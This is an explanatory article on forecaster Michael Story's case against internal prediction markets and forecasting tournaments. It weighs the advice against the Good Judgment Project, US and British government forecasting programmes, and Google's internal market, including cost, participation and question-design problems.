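# Michael Story on forecasting in organizations and government

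## Michael Story and the forecasting methods the advice concerns

Michael Story is a forecaster who began as a volunteer in a US government research programme, later managed Good Judgment Inc., a company that sells forecasts, and founded the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting in 2022. Leaders often ask Story about setting up a prediction market or forecasting tournament among their own staff. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, Story reports nearly always advising against it, mainly because such systems tend to give accurate answers to questions the organization cares less about. In *Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Telling the Future, Story said forecasters should instead "hug very close to decision makers" and learn what options those people have.

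### How tournaments and markets combine opinions

Forecasters in this field work on questions with a definite answer and a deadline. Story's example is whether, before 31 October 2024, North Korea will test-launch an intercontinental missile that flies more than 900 miles. Written rules called resolution criteria define in advance what counts as a yes.

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for a set list of questions, and the organizers rank them by accuracy once the answers are known. The organizers also need a rule for combining the participants' probabilities into one forecast. The simplest is to take the average. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022; the first author uses a forum pen name), a review for the consultancy Arb Research, describes a more elaborate rule. It takes each selected participant's latest forecast,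 gives more weight to people with better records, and then moves the combined probability towards 0 or 1.

Forecasters call that last step extremizing. They do it because each participant holds only part of the evidence. If ten people who have read different reports all arrive at 70%, their combined evidence probably supports a higher figure. One common rule raises the odds to a power. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%.

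A prediction market produces a single number through trade. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, and the current price is 60 cents. A trader who puts the probability at 75% expects to gain 15 cents on each contract and so buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think 60% is too high sell, which pushes the price down. The price at which the two sides balance can be read as a probability. Nobody has to assign weights to the traders' judgments, because confident traders stake more, and traders who are often wrong lose money and with it their influence on the price. The market needs enough people willing to trade. If there are too few, the organizers may have to install an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell.

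Prediction markets don't have to use real money. O'Malley (2015), in *Harvesting the wisdom of the crowd*, describes a market in which each participant received 50,000 units of an invented currency called Inklings. In the 2023 interview, Story treated surveys of forecasters and prediction markets as different ways to produce a combined view more accurate than any one person's. The advice against internal systems, which an organization runs for itself with its own staff as participants, covers both methods.

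### How forecasters measure accuracy

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, somebody who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

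The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all questions:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so that score is a useful baseline for forecasts that add no information.

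The squaring also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who always answers 50%. Some publications add up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. Percentage differences between scores are safer to compare because the doubling doesn't change them. When researchers in this field call one group "30% more accurate" than another, they generally mean that its Brier score was 30% lower, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* confirms for the figures below.

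### The Good Judgment Project

Much of the enthusiasm for these methods goes back to the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA grew out of the reforms that followed the failure to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken belief in Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The programme aimed to make intelligence forecasts more accurate, precise and timely by finding better ways to "elicit, weight, and combine" the judgments of many analysts. According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, an account by project researchers, IARPA chose five university and industry teams to compete.

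The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock had previously spent two decades collecting some 82,000 predictions from 284 pundits and experts, who on average did no better than chance. To find people who could do better, the project recruited through blogs, personal networks and email, and required little more than an undergraduate degree and a willingness to try. It drew more than 9,000 participants in all. From 2011, IARPA posed about 100 to 150 questions a year. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that participants received $150 for meeting a minimum level of participation, whatever their accuracy, and that the reward for doing well was a place on a public leaderboard of the top 20. Story remembered the payment as $250 in Amazon vouchers.

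The researchers assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to teams, where they could share information and debate their reasons. They also taught forecasters about common errors such as confirmation bias, favouring evidence for what one already believes. After the first year they took the most accurate 2%, named them superforecasters and put them in teams of their own. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* notes that nobody had planned for this group, which became the best-known part of the project.

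In a 2017 paper that Yagudin quotes in the discussion of the Arb review, Mellers and colleagues reported that the superforecasters became more accurate after their selection. If their first-year result had been only luck, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average the next year, so the improvement suggests that skill explained at least part of that result. But elite teams also gave them better colleagues, so the improvement does not measure individual talent alone.

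Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two senior staff of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, report that the project was 35% to 72% more accurate than the four rival teams. Tetlock's summary, which AI Impacts quotes, compares methods within the project. Ordinary forecasters who worked in teams were about 10% more accurate than the combined view of the crowd. Prediction markets beat those teams by roughly 20%, and superforecaster teams beat the markets by 15% to 30%.

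This may not fully carry over to an ordinary workplace, because the volunteers had selected themselves. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that about 1.5% of 14,300 participants reached superforecaster status over more than a decade. At a London gathering of superforecasters in 2015, O'Malley sat next to the dean of a business school's MBA students, heard a question from somebody at the Bank of England, and concluded that most of those present were not ordinary people.

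### The disputed lead over intelligence analysts

The project's most widely repeated result is that superforecasters reportedly beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, although the analysts could read secret material. The figure became public on 1 November 2013, when David Ignatius wrote in The Washington Post that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to intercepts. The Washington Times repeated it in April 2014. In 2015, Story more cautiously attributed it to "unconfirmed leaks". *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) still makes the general claim that the project was more accurate than analysts who had classified information.

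People usually cite a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and colleagues for the figure. They compared the project's best method with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market for government analysts, on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's method scored about 0.15 and the market about 0.23, a lead of 34.7%. It is unclear whether Ignatius had seen any of this. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when the column appeared.

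A more serious problem is that Goldstein and colleagues compared entries that differed in both forecasters and method, so the 34.7% reflects both differences. The project's entry combined survey answers from regular volunteers and some superforecasters, using the weighting and extremizing rule described above. The analysts' entry was a market with apparently little trading. No entry consisted of superforecasters alone, and Good Judgment accepts that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

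technicalities and Yagudin tried to separate the two. When the project's volunteers traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. On these figures the algorithm accounts for much of the lead. Goldstein and colleagues had also picked the winning method after the event from about twenty, though they answered that several others came within 2% of it.

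Good Judgment can partly reply that superforecasters had their own market the following year, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the winning method on the same questions. If the method beat the analysts by 34.7% and the superforecasters' market matched the method, superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts too. But the two comparisons come from different years and used different questions, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer this argument only as the closest comparison the data allow.

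There is also doubt about the analysts' side of the comparison. A commenter on the Arb review, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, observed that the analysts' market may not have measured expertise at all, since a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been guessing at the price of the rouble. Forecasts from a market of analysts also differ from the reports that analysts write for a living. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, extracted 99 forecasts from 41 such reports, asked experienced analysts to translate the wording into probabilities, and found the market more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the conclusion because the translators' scores for the reports closely tracked the scores of their own forecasts, so the study may have measured the translators' accuracy rather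 than the reports'.

Forecasts from volunteers without secret information, combined by a good algorithm, gave better probabilities on 139 set questions than an internal market of analysts did. The popular version of the claim goes further than this result supports. The result is also awkward for a manager who wants to set up an internal market.

### From volunteer to critic

Story joined the project in about 2011, as a university student, through an email with the subject line "Philip Tetlock requests your help". Story became one of the superforecasters and organized their public conference at the London School of Economics in October 2015. Good Judgment later listed Story as its managing director. The Swift Centre followed in 2022.

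In Quillette's 2015 article *Inside the Superforecasters*, Story called the idea that forecasting is a skill separate from knowledge of a subject "absolutely revolutionary" for intelligence organizations, because nearly all of them recruited by regional expertise and assumed that accuracy would follow. Story said an amateur with a good record would generally outperform an expert without one.

In January 2022 Story wrote on Twitter that after years of forecasting and more than 1,000 answered questions, it was surprisingly hard to find a forecast that had changed anyone's course and brought them a meaningful benefit. In the Telling the Future interview, Story said this was because researchers had learned how to answer a given list of questions accurately, but decision makers seldom have a list. They have a vague worry about some country, and a forecaster can often help them most by warning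 them about something they had not considered.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The 2015 claim was about whom to hire, and Story has not withdrawn it. The essay still recommends tournaments for finding talented forecasters, and calls the Good Judgment Project "a study of people". But Story came to doubt that the probabilities such a contest produces are worth much to the organization that pays for them. Story has a commercial interest in this view because the Swift Centre sells an alternative, which the essay introduces under the heading "Talking my own book".

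### The date of the essay

The essay appeared on Story's Substack newsletter, *Too long to tweet*, probably in early December 2022. A reader's comment beneath it links to a Twitter post of 7 December 2022 that seems to respond to the essay, and Sempere (2023) lists it in *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022*. Story opens by disputing a "recent paper" on why intelligence agencies have not adopted these systems, probably the case study that Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) had published in October. A year earlier, in the review *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), the forecasting group Samotsvety had also recommended against prediction markets inside companies.

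The North Korean missile question could have been written in December 2022 even though its deadline is October 2024, so the deadline doesn't show that the essay was revised later. A December 2024 copy of Reletter's *Too long to tweet* page, which indexes the newsletter, lists the essay only once, as two years old. Small edits may still have been made, since there is no earlier copy to compare with the current text.

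People sometimes refer to a version of the essay on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Story's account there, MWStory, listed six comments and no posts in April 2025, so Story had probably not posted the essay there by then. In one of the comments, Story makes a related complaint that thousands of people in the movement know forecasting only as "fun competitions which have been optimised for their enjoyment", and that those competitions have very little to do with informing a decision maker.

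## Deciding whether to run an internal market or tournament

Story thinks forecasters are being partly self-serving when they say, as they often do, that organizations reject their methods because officials dislike probabilities, protect their turf or haven't heard of the evidence. The leaders who ask for Story's advice are already keen on forecasting. In the Telling the Future interview, Story added that organizations which tried forecasting and then gave it up can't have been culturally opposed to it. These cases suggest that enthusiasm at the top is not enough, though they don't rule out resistance lower down, such as from department heads under a keen director.

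A leader can turn each of Story's five reasons into a question to ask before spending any money. Narrow questions and missed warnings are problems for any internal system because it scores people on a fixed list of questions, though good question design can reduce both. Cost and participation depend mostly on the organization's budget and size. The fifth reason, that a contest mainly reveals things about its participants, matters only if the organization wants to learn something else.

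### Will fair questions cover what the organization cares about?

A contest needs questions whose answers nobody can dispute afterwards. Story's question about a North Korean missile test specifies an event, a threshold of 900 miles and a date. But a minister wants to know "How worried should we be about North Korea?", or what to do about it.

Suppose the staff's combined forecast is 80%. The minister learns that a launch is likely, but not whether it would be a bargaining move or a step towards war, or whether sending ships to the region would help. The outcome wouldn't settle much either. A missile that flew 850 miles would count as a "no", as would one launched a day after the deadline that flew 2,000 miles, though either should worry the minister about as much as a "yes". The question also needs a rule for measuring distance, because a missile fired steeply upwards can travel thousands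 of miles and land a few hundred miles from its launch site. Such rules make the contest fairer but give the minister no more information.

Story traces the problem to a conflict between the organizer's two goals, getting useful information and keeping people playing. The players mainly want a fair and enjoyable game, so to keep them, the organizer writes more questions like the one about the missile and fewer like the minister's. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* likewise criticizes forecasters in general for spending weeks on the exact definitions of words and far less time on the issues that organizations face.

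This argument is strongest in strategy and diplomacy, where a decision rests on many judgments at once. It is weaker for everyday operations, where a question like "Will the new payroll system go live by 1 March?" has a clear answer and a deadline, and is exactly what the finance director wants to know. An organization can also divide a broad worry into several narrow questions, such as ones about a nuclear test or troop movements near the border, and read the answers together. But writing a dozen good questions takes far longer than writing one, and somebody still has to judge what the answers mean for the decision. Samotsvety also listed the difficulty of writing good and informative questions among the likely causes of failure in companies, though the group was much more confident that company markets fail to catch on than it was about the reasons.

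The wording is strict partly because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, traders exploit rules that differ from the common-sense meaning of a question. An AI forecaster has no money at stake, so a user can ask it to answer the question as intended. A manager can do the same with a trusted colleague. In both cases the organization gets a more relevant answer but has no clean way to check it.

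### Does the organization already know what to ask?

A fixed list of questions leaves no room for the unexpected warnings that Story values most, and by the time someone adds a danger to the list, it may be too late. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* describes senior government officials who often don't know which risks to look at.

Public markets have a similar weakness. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal market, counted 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large public platforms, about risks such as military strikes and bank failures. These markets had attracted $3.8 billion in trades. Schwarz concluded that they help people monitor known risks but not detect new ones, because a risk must already be big news before it attracts enough traders. This supports Story's conclusion, but the problem Story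 describes is that nobody has written the question, rather than that too few people trade on it.

Still, people can learn of a danger from a question someone else wrote. In February 2020, Schwarz learned about COVID-19 from the forecasting site Metaculus and avoided being stranded by cancelling a trip. Inside a company, a production manager who had never considered that a supplier might go bankrupt could learn of the risk from a buyer's question about it. Only one employee needs to see the danger, provided staff can add their own questions. But somebody then has to check every submission, and an employee who spots an urgent danger would do better to phone the manager.

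A different reply appears in the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a post that attacks charitable spending on the field. A commenter who works for the charity Founders Pledge had investigated a grant for a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone the commenter spoke to saw good forecasts as a side effect of the work that produces them, such as finding useful questions and bringing serious disagreements into the open. If they are right, an organization might start a forecasting project because it does not know what to ask. Story's objection to a contest would still hold, since a team can find its questions in a workshop without scoring anybody.

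### Does it want to learn about the world or about its staff?

Story thinks most of the useful information from a tournament is about the participants, such as who is well calibrated, who does better in a team, and who changes their mind in sensible steps. As evidence, Story points out that people remember the Good Judgment Project for discovering superforecasters. Story has heard its forecasts cited only in anecdotes about the people who made them.

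That is weak evidence that the forecasts had no use. A forecast about 2013 loses its value once 2013 is over, even if it helped at the time, while a discovery about people can stay useful for decades. An organizer also can't rank staff without first collecting their probabilities for real events, so every tournament produces some information about the world. Whether anyone wants that information depends on the questions, so this reason adds little to the argument about the missile. It is more useful for prompting the organization to decide what it wants from a tournament.

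An organization that does want to rank its staff needs a lot of questions. Suppose every event in a tournament has a true probability of 70%, one employee always says 70%, and another always says 60%. After 20 independent questions, the less accurate employee will have the better Brier score about 23% of the time, and the two will tie about 16% of the time. After 100 questions, the less accurate employee will still be ahead about 12% of the time. Larger differences in skill show up after fewer questions, but a leaderboard based on a dozen questions is weak evidence of anyone's skill.

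Rankings can also cause friction. Samotsvety listed social disruption, which is not among Story's five problems, as a probable reason that company markets fail. This could happen if a junior analyst publicly beats the head of department, or if a low market price contradicts a manager's promise about a deadline.

### Can it pay for the system?

Story finds it surprising that economists recommend these systems and seldom mention what they cost. An organization has to pay for:

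- a platform that suits the way its staff prefer to contribute;
- a project lead who keeps people interested;
- a prize fund or some market-making mechanism;
- a great deal of time to think up and proofread questions.

Story says this normally comes to six figures at least, but gives no breakdown or currency. The list leaves out the participants' time. If 100 employees each spend an hour a week for 48 weeks, at a cost to the firm of $50 an hour, that adds $240,000. A small trial with volunteers and existing software could cost much less than Story's minimum, so the figure works best as a rule of thumb for a full system.

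Whether the price is reasonable depends on how often the forecasts change a decision. Suppose a company will gain $1 million from a product launch if the product is ready and lose $1 million if it is not. Managers think there is a 60% chance it will be ready, which gives the launch an expected value of $200,000, so they plan to go ahead. An internal market forecast of 70% would not change that plan, but a correct forecast of 40% would mean an expected loss of $200,000, which the company could avoid by cancelling. If there is a one in four chance that the market produces that 40% forecast, it is worth $50,000 on this decision. The company would need two such decisions to recover even $100,000, and its managers would have to act on the forecasts. Small gains in accuracy matter even less. The Founders Pledge commenter knew of no important institution that could usefully respond differently to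 forecasts of 63% and 65%.

Story judges whether forecasts are useful by whether customers will pay for them. In a comment on the EA Forum, MWStory asked what better evidence there could be than payment from organizations whose survival depends on such information. Story also asked why owners aren't paying for forecasts if they care more about good predictions than executives do. The test is a good guard against forecasters' enthusiasm, but it can miss real benefits. When a forecast prevents a mistake, the buyer never sees the loss and may conclude that the money was wasted.

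AI has made forecasts cheaper since Story wrote the essay. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten asked an AI system from FutureSearch, the company Schwarz now runs, whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The answer, 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody will know until 2040 who was closest, but according to the same article, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters were by then too close to tell apart. In a reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, wrote that AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper.

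Cheap forecasts weaken Story's complaint about the cost of forecasting in general, but they do less to justify internal contests. An employer who can buy a probability about North Korea for $8 has little reason to run a staff contest on the question. The remaining reason to ask employees is that they know things outsiders don't, such as whether the engineers privately expect a delay.

### Will enough people take part?

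Story says that most people don't like forecasting and that those who join public forecasting sites are unusual. The sites share many users, so the pool is smaller than it looks. Story suggests that people prefer bets that depend on luck. The most popular betting product is the lottery, where a ticket bought on impulse in five minutes is as likely to win as one chosen after 40 hours of analysis.

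A company with 100,000 employees can live with this because it needs only the 100 or so who are most interested, or 0.1% of the workforce. Smaller organizations cannot count on finding as many:

| Employees | Participants if 0.1% join | Share needed for 100 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

If 0.1% of staff took part, a firm of 500 would have half a participant. Story used that figure to illustrate how few participants a large company needs, not as a measured participation rate. A small firm where the director plays every week might get a far higher share of its staff to join. But one reader who commented on the essay had been planning a tournament for about 100 staff, and said it reminded them how hard it would be to persuade most of them to join.

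A small organization may not need 100 people, though. An economics researcher who replied to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* reported that five forecasts already capture much of the benefit of a crowd, and ten capture more. A simple model shows why. Suppose that all forecasters make errors of the same typical size and that the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. An average of *n* forecasts then reduces the expected squared error by this proportion:

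Reduction = (1 − *r*) × (1 − 1/*n*)

Averaging forecasts cannot remove the errors that people share, which limits how much accuracy a crowd of any size can gain. Five people achieve 80% of the maximum gain, ten achieve 90% and 100 achieve 99%. A firm of 500 could get most of the benefit by asking ten well-informed employees for their probabilities.

This reply works better for surveys than for markets. The researcher expected markets to need more people, since traders can see the current price and may follow one another. Another commenter doubted that crowds on general forecasting sites help much with detailed technical questions, because the researcher's results came from people who knew the subject. That point partly favours an employer, who can choose the ten people who know most. Surveying them is also much cheaper and less like a game than the systems Story advises against.

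### Why would anyone trade?

In the Telling the Future interview, Story objected to the idea that an organizer can get free information just by opening a market and reading the price, because traders "have to get compensated somehow". They don't take part to produce information for the organizer, and they stay away if the questions are dull and the rewards small.

Story doubted that legalizing prediction markets would be enough to make them flourish, though Americans often told him it would. He pointed to Britain, where they are legal. Betfair Exchange, one of the country's biggest gambling sites, has markets on many unusual subjects, but very few people trade in them, and those who do may stake trivial sums for fun.

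The American boom since then has shown that Story underestimated the total demand for betting on events, but the contrast he described between popular and useful topics has largely held. Kalshi and Polymarket now handle billions of dollars a month. Schwarz found that sport accounts for roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's volume. Serious subjects attract traders when they are already in the news, and the median market on a risk had $82,000 in trades. Less dramatic subjects attract little trading. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets averaged only $8,000 each, and one put the chance of more than 35,000 German cases in a week at 3% shortly before the Omicron variant pushed cases above that number.

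Story said organizers inside companies nearly always report that staff will join markets for fun without payment, but that a market on whether a deal will close, what the next quarter will look like or what price the company will pay in a merger is "just dead". This rules out the easiest answer to the missile problem, which was to ask about deals and deadlines, because there the precise question is also the important one. However, Story was summarizing conversations and gave no names or figures, so the experience of particular companies is a better test.

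Unlike Betfair, an employer can also overcome a shortage of participants by paying people to take part, giving them working time for it or assigning the task to those who know the subject. Schwarz instead used entertaining questions to attract Google's staff, as the company's 2005 market had done. But on Kalshi and Polymarket, Schwarz has not seen growth in entertaining markets consistently lead to growth in useful ones, so an organization should not assume that people who join for the entertaining questions will also forecast sales.

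Mike Bishop, another reader of the essay, called it "a good reality check" and replied that the best organizations could use its observations to build better systems than earlier ones. That is a fair answer to the objections about question design and rewards, but it is less helpful to a firm of 500 with no budget.

### When Story would recommend a contest

Story makes an exception for subjects where people have strong reasons to lie or where emotion leads them into honest mistakes. A penalty for being wrong deters people who know they are bluffing, while those who sincerely believe something false enter and lose money or standing over time. Story's example is a disease outbreak, when the public is frightened, institutions are protecting themselves and politics limits what is acceptable to say. A market or tournament then gives people a reason to state their real views, though Story accepts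 that some of its questions won't address what matters.

This works only if the penalty matters more than the reason to lie. A project manager who would lose a budget by admitting to a delay won't be deterred by losing play money. The organizer needs other people who know about the delay and can trade without the manager finding out. Under those conditions, the exception could cover many ordinary business situations, because employees often have reasons to keep bad news from their superiors. That may be the best argument for an internal market, but Story does not discuss how common such reasons are. Samotsvety also allowed exceptions, including the use of markets in limited contexts.

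The other exception is the search for skilled forecasters, whom an organization can consult when it is uncertain. Story recalls that during the pandemic, British politicians were briefing journalists that the health minister was deluded to expect a vaccine soon. Meanwhile, the superforecaster Jonny Kitson was telling people that one was about to arrive and to plan for it. Story's friends were also ahead of official advice on masks and airborne transmission. But most of these useful views appeared on Twitter, in private briefing documents and in group chats rather than on the forecasting platforms.

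Story compares tournaments to wrestling at the ancient Olympics. A man who could beat the best wrestlers in Athens would probably be valuable in battle. But if he saw the Spartans coming, took off his sword and armour, and covered himself in oil to wrestle, he would be confusing the test with the job. On this view, an organization should use a tournament to choose its advisers and then let them advise more naturally.

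The comparison holds only if skill at set questions carries over to open-ended advice. It may well do so in part, since both require weighing evidence and admitting uncertainty. But spotting a danger that nobody has listed is a different task, and tournaments don't score it. The pandemic stories are encouraging, but Story chose them afterwards from among friends and does not say how often the same people raised false alarms. An organization that only wants good forecasters can hire people with good records on public forecasting sites instead of running a tournament. Running its own makes more sense if the advisers must come from its staff, for example because they need to see secret documents or know how the business works.

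## Checking the advice against organizations that tried

Story and the researchers whose paper he disputes agree that few of the large organizations that tried markets and tournaments have kept them. Story mostly blames the systems for this, while the researchers mostly blame the organizations.

The disputed paper is almost certainly *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), by Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz. Story lists the three barriers from its abstract in the same order and almost the same words: bureaucratic politics, decision makers' lack of interest in probability estimates, and lack of knowledge about the platforms' accuracy.

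### Why US officials thought forecasting had failed

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals with a median of 12 years in government. The researchers had drawn up five possible explanations in advance and sorted each person's answers under as many as seemed to fit.

| Barrier | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) |
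| Decision makers' lack of interest | 14 (56%) |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 12 (48%) |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) |
| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) |

When the interviewees cited bureaucratic politics, they mostly meant that analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts and that no office had the job of promoting them. One said that crowd forecasting threatens the hierarchy because it gives a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's. Another thought middle managers would fear a record of their mistakes. On accuracy, one former user of intelligence tools had assumed the platform was for bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job".

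The method probably steered people towards answers of this kind. The researchers' main question was how to turn new forecasting initiatives into permanent programmes, not why the earlier ones had failed. People answering that question tend to talk about budgets, mandates and senior sponsors. The researchers also found most of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or academic contacts. None of their five explanations was that the systems cost too much or warned people too late. This gives some support to Story's charge that the emphasis on bureaucracy and ignorance is "self-serving".

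However, several answers that the researchers filed under "lack of interest" are close to Story's first reason. One interviewee complained that forecasters had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful" by asking only about things they could measure. Another said few major decisions depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. A third found the forecasts interesting but "not immediately relevant". The 56% therefore includes both officials who don't care for probabilities and officials who might have welcomed them on a better question, and the published figures don't show how many were in each group.

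Story also replies that organizations keen enough to try forecasting gave it up too. In the American case, the people keen on forecasting worked in different places from those who were supposed to use the forecasts.

### A market that nobody had the job of using

IARPA, the research agency behind the Good Judgment Project, launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market in 2010 with an office of the Director of National Intelligence. It ran on a classified network, and analysts traded with points instead of money. Samotin and colleagues report about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, an average of about 44 each. One interviewee remembered that many analysts took part because they enjoyed it. So Story's fifth reason, that most staff won't take part, doesn't explain what happened, at least in a workforce this large.

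The market appeared to be more accurate than the analysts' written reports, though the comparison is disputed. It was less accurate than the Good Judgment Project's algorithm, and it was poorly calibrated on the 99 forecasts that researchers extracted from those reports. Of 15 events that it gave a 60% to 80% chance, only four happened.

Most of all, the market lacked readers. The same interviewee estimated that analysts cited it in 10 to 20 finished reports over its life, which is at best one citation for every 9,500 forecasts. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's joint assessments, had agreed to take the market over but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders then decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job, and the funding expired in 2020.

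*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) describes this as a familiar way for government research to fail. A research agency gets a tool working, but no operational agency will pay to finish and adopt it. The paper adds that some of the American programmes never had a clear intended user. This isn't independent confirmation, because the paper shares an author with Samotin and colleagues, also reports 25 interviews, and quotes some of the same remarks. But the writer of an intelligence blog had expected something similar in *A hard look at prediction markets* (2008), two years before the market opened, arguing that analysts under deadline pressure nearly always go back to the methods they know.

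The case therefore partly supports Story's first reason and adds a cause not among the five. A research agency's enthusiasm doesn't mean that the analysts or their readers ever wanted the forecasts. Many interviewees thought a senior "champion" could have changed this by demanding crowd forecasts in reports. Sixty percent would have required analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement, though others feared that analysts would do so only as a formality. A champion can get a forecast into a report, but readers will still ignore it if it doesn't answer a question they have.

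The 2026 post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that years of spending on the field have produced too few tangible gains, and the market is a good example. Citations are a narrow measure, since an analyst might change a judgment after seeing the market price without mentioning it. The source of the estimate, whom the paper calls Interviewee 25, also said the output was hard to cite under the rules for finished reports. Even so, a decade of work by thousands of people should have left more evidence of use.

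In 2021 the US National Intelligence Council announced a new attempt at crowd forecasting, and its first platform, INFER, opened to the public in February 2022. Ciocca and colleagues asked their interviewees how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years, and the average answer was 74%. In May 2026, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro were still advising analysts on how to combine forecasting with their established techniques, in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*.

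### Cosmic Bazaar, the British tournament

The British government launched Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020, partly in response to the American programmes. Unlike in those programmes, participants give probabilities directly instead of trading, use only public information, and can log in from home. They are also anonymous, so a junior official can contradict an ambassador without either knowing the other's rank.

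By April 2021, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. About 200 of them took part regularly, and 30 to 40 questions were open at any time. Ciocca and colleagues count 19,000 forecasts by November, so the pace had risen from about 800 a month in the first year to nearly 1,300. Story, by contrast, says most firms struggle to keep people interested. The organizers gave out virtual badges and branded notebooks instead of prize money. This avoided one of the costs Story lists, but the government still needed software and people to write the questions.

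Story's second reason is that a fixed list of questions can't warn an organization about something it hasn't considered. In October 2020, the organizers asked about Mozambique, which officials preoccupied with the pandemic were likely to neglect. The answers suggested that the risk of jihadist violence was greater than officials had thought, which turned out to be right, and other officials then looked at the country more closely. This doesn't refute Story's point, because somebody had to think of Mozambique first. But a tournament can evidently correct how much importance an organization gives to a danger it already knows about.

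Cosmic Bazaar's organizers also wanted to find a group of consistently good forecasters who could help in a crisis, which Story recommends. The official who trains British analysts described the top 20 or so as "incredibly accurate". Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* notes that the results are not public, so nobody outside the government can check that claim. Ciocca and colleagues nonetheless call the tournament a success, mainly because so many people from different departments take part, a standard the American market also met.

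The programme lasted longer than Story's general account would suggest. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration* records that the programme was still active in late 2023, when it shared a set of questions with INFER on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet. There is little public evidence that its forecasts changed what the government did, apart from the Mozambique case and some early use by teams working on COVID-19 and counter-terrorism.

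### Google's two markets

Google's first prediction market is the hardest case for Story's argument about questions. Employees started it in 2005, and everyone at the company could trade. By the start of 2008, about 1,500 people had made some 70,000 trades on almost 300 questions. That July, *Google Gets Answers as Staff Bets on GMail, ‘Star Wars’ Success* (Harrison, 2008) reported 2,000 traders and about 370 subjects, and said that managers consulted the results in strategy meetings.

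Google's prediction market concentrated on the company's quarterly goals, such as how many people would use Gmail or whether a product would launch on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) found in *Corporate Prediction Markets* that it covered more than 60% of these goals. Google could do this because its managers already had to give every goal a number and a deadline, which in effect served as the market's resolution criteria. A company with goals like "improve customer satisfaction" would have to add a number and a deadline before opening a market on them. Google left out some goals because it couldn't share the details with all its staff.

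The prices were fairly accurate. For a question such as the number of Gmail users, an expert divided the possible answers into five ranges that seemed equally likely, which amounts to a forecast of 20% for each. Prices from the first day of trading were more accurate than those forecasts. This is a modest test, since the expert was trying to design a balanced question, and Cowgill had helped to create the market. Traders were also too optimistic about Google, though this bias had disappeared by the end of the study period.

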